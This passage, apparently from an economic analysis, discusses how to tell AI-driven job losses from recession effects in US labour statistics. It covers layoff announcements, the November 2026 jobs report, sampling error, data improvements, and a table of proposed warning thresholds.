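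Wages will probably change later than employment. Firms rarely cut the pay of people they already employ, and base pay in the jobs most exposed to AI has barely changed even as young workers' employment in those jobs has fallen.

The best way to tell whether AI or a recession is causing job losses is to compare output with employment, since both usually fall in a recession. The comparison has to be made within firms or industries, because the national figures already show strong growth with little hiring, which an ageing population could explain. Insurance is one industry to examine. Daniel Zhao, Glassdoor's chief economist, told Carbonaro that employment there has fallen for 13 months in a row. By contrast, professional and business services, which include law, consulting and much software work, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.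 A firm that moves work to a contractor also produces more per employee, so an outside researcher would need to see its spending on contractors as well.

Participation alone doesn't separate displaced workers from retired ones, so Michaud recommends watching the number of people who want a job, whether or not they are looking. This excludes most people who have retired by choice. A narrower official measure counts "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. There were 651,000 in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025), and 448,000 in October 2026. The fall is larger than sampling error would explain, which is some evidence that displaced workers have not been dropping out of the unemployment count.

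### What employers say about layoffs

The most quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the reasons companies give for cuts. Companies cited AI for 6,280 announced cuts in November 2025, or 9% of that month's total, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). In March 2026 they cited it for 15,341, or 25%, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. By May AI was the most common reason, cited for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, or 40%, according to CME Group (2026).

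The May figure for AI layoffs equals about 2% of the roughly 1.6 million people US employers lay off in a typical month. It counts announcements, some of which firms may carry out much later or not at all. One or two very large companies can also change a month's total.

A bigger problem is that nobody checks the reasons companies give for layoffs. Telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are weak or that the firm hired too many people. One forecaster on Metaculus is "quite skeptical" that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. And if employers mainly respond to AI by leaving posts unfilled, there are no layoffs to count. A rising count of layoffs attributed to AI therefore shows that companies are more willing to blame AI, but it is only weak evidence that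 AI is replacing more people.

Official layoff notices are harder to exaggerate. US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and in 2025 New York State began asking on its notice form whether automation was a reason. But the state still relies on employers to report the reason themselves.

### Reading the November 2026 report

Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November jobs report, which showed a loss of 6,000 jobs but unemployment of only 4.0%. The Bureau also cut its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Olu Sonola of the rating agency Fitch called the report "a shocker", according to Carbonaro, while Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", according to Rainey.

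Sampling error could account for much of the surprise. The monthly change in jobs has a margin of error of plus or minus 122,000 at 90% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. That range includes the 90,000 that analysts expected.

A loss of 6,000 jobs is more worrying when the labour force is growing. If the labour force grew by 100,000 a month, losing 6,000 jobs every month would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.7 percentage points in a year. If the labour force stayed the same size, the rate would rise by only 0.04 points, and if it shrank by 100,000 a month, the rate would fall. Weinberg argues that employers can't add many jobs because the labour force is shrinking and most people who want a job already have one.

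The labour force has probably stopped growing, but it may not have shrunk much. It fell by 178,000 in November after rising by 421,000 in October, and monthly changes of this size are mostly noise. Much of the fall over the past year came from January's new population estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that they account for 0.4 percentage points of the 0.62-point fall in the participation rate between March 2025 and March 2026, and the remaining 0.22 points could be chance.

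Slow pay growth also counts against Weinberg's reading. If workers were scarce, employers would have to offer more to attract them, but hourly earnings rose by only 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021 and less than inflation of 3.7%. This suggests that employers' demand for workers has weakened too. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in November, because the largest losses Rainey listed were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do relatively little of the work.

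### What would improve the data

The Census Bureau plans to let people answer the household survey online from 2027, which could raise response rates and pay for a larger sample. Officials told GAO that a lack of funds may delay this change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its model of new and closing firms in February 2026 to reduce later corrections. But in 2025 the government abolished three committees of outside experts and data users that had advised on such changes. GAO recommended that the Bureau plan how to replace their advice.

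Some experts also want the Bureau to use more administrative records. Employers already report about 97% of US jobs to state unemployment insurance programmes, but in most states these reports omit the worker's occupation. Adding it would let researchers compare jobs exposed to AI with others across almost the whole workforce, with no sampling error, although the records take months to arrive.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a law that would make large companies report layoffs due to AI to the Labor Department. The law would produce a fuller count than Challenger's but would still rely on companies to decide what AI had caused. Researchers would learn more if a sample of firms had to report how they use AI, along with their hiring, output and spending on contractors. They could then compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't, as Humlum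 and Vestergaard did in Denmark.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The thresholds below are proposals, not official standards. Each survey threshold is slightly above the error calculated or reported for that statistic. The 1% threshold for employment in exposed industries is twice the largest recent annual correction to total employment. The threshold for benefit claims is the level they would reach if AI displaced 10 million people over five years. The table omits employers' stated reasons because nobody can estimate the error in them.

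Watching more signals makes a false alarm more likely. If six unrelated signals each have a 5% chance of crossing their threshold by luck in a given quarter, there is a 26% chance that at least one will, but only a 3% chance that two or more will. A single crossing is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it would be strong evidence of rapid job loss only if at least two of the first six signals crossed their thresholds and stayed past them for a second quarter.

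Waiting for that second quarter to confirm the signal would take about seven months, and at the pace of the financial crisis, unemployment would rise by more than two percentage points in that time. Governments could start cheap preparations, such as hiring staff to process claims, when the threshold is first crossed.

The two-signal rule guards against sampling error but not against a shock that affects all exposed jobs at once, as higher interest rates may have done in 2022. Construction employment is a partial check because the industry is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. If construction jobs are disappearing too, higher interest rates are the more likely cause.

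| Signal | Raises belief in rapid job loss | Lowers it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding rate in exposed jobs compared with others | Falls by 4 points or more over a year | Full-year averages show no fall | Searches longer since 2023, but no comparable yearly figure |
| Separation rate in exposed jobs compared with others | Rises by 0.2 points or more over a year | Full-year averages show no rise | No sign of faster job loss |
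| Graduates' unemployment compared with young people without degrees | Rises by 2 points or more over a year | No rise for two more summers | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
| Employment in exposed industries | Falls by 1% or more over a year while their output grows | Grows along with output | Up in professional and business services, down in insurance |
| Participation, after removing new population estimates | Falls by 0.4 points or more over a year, and discouraged workers rise by 150,000 | Steady, with no rise in discouraged workers | Down about 0.3 points; discouraged workers down about 200,000 |
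| New benefit claims, four-week average | Above 235,000, with most of the rise in exposed jobs | Any rise is no larger in exposed jobs | 195,000 |
| Sahm rule | Reaches 0.5 and exposed jobs shrink more than in similar past recessions | Reaches 0.5 and they shrink no more than in those recessions | About zero |
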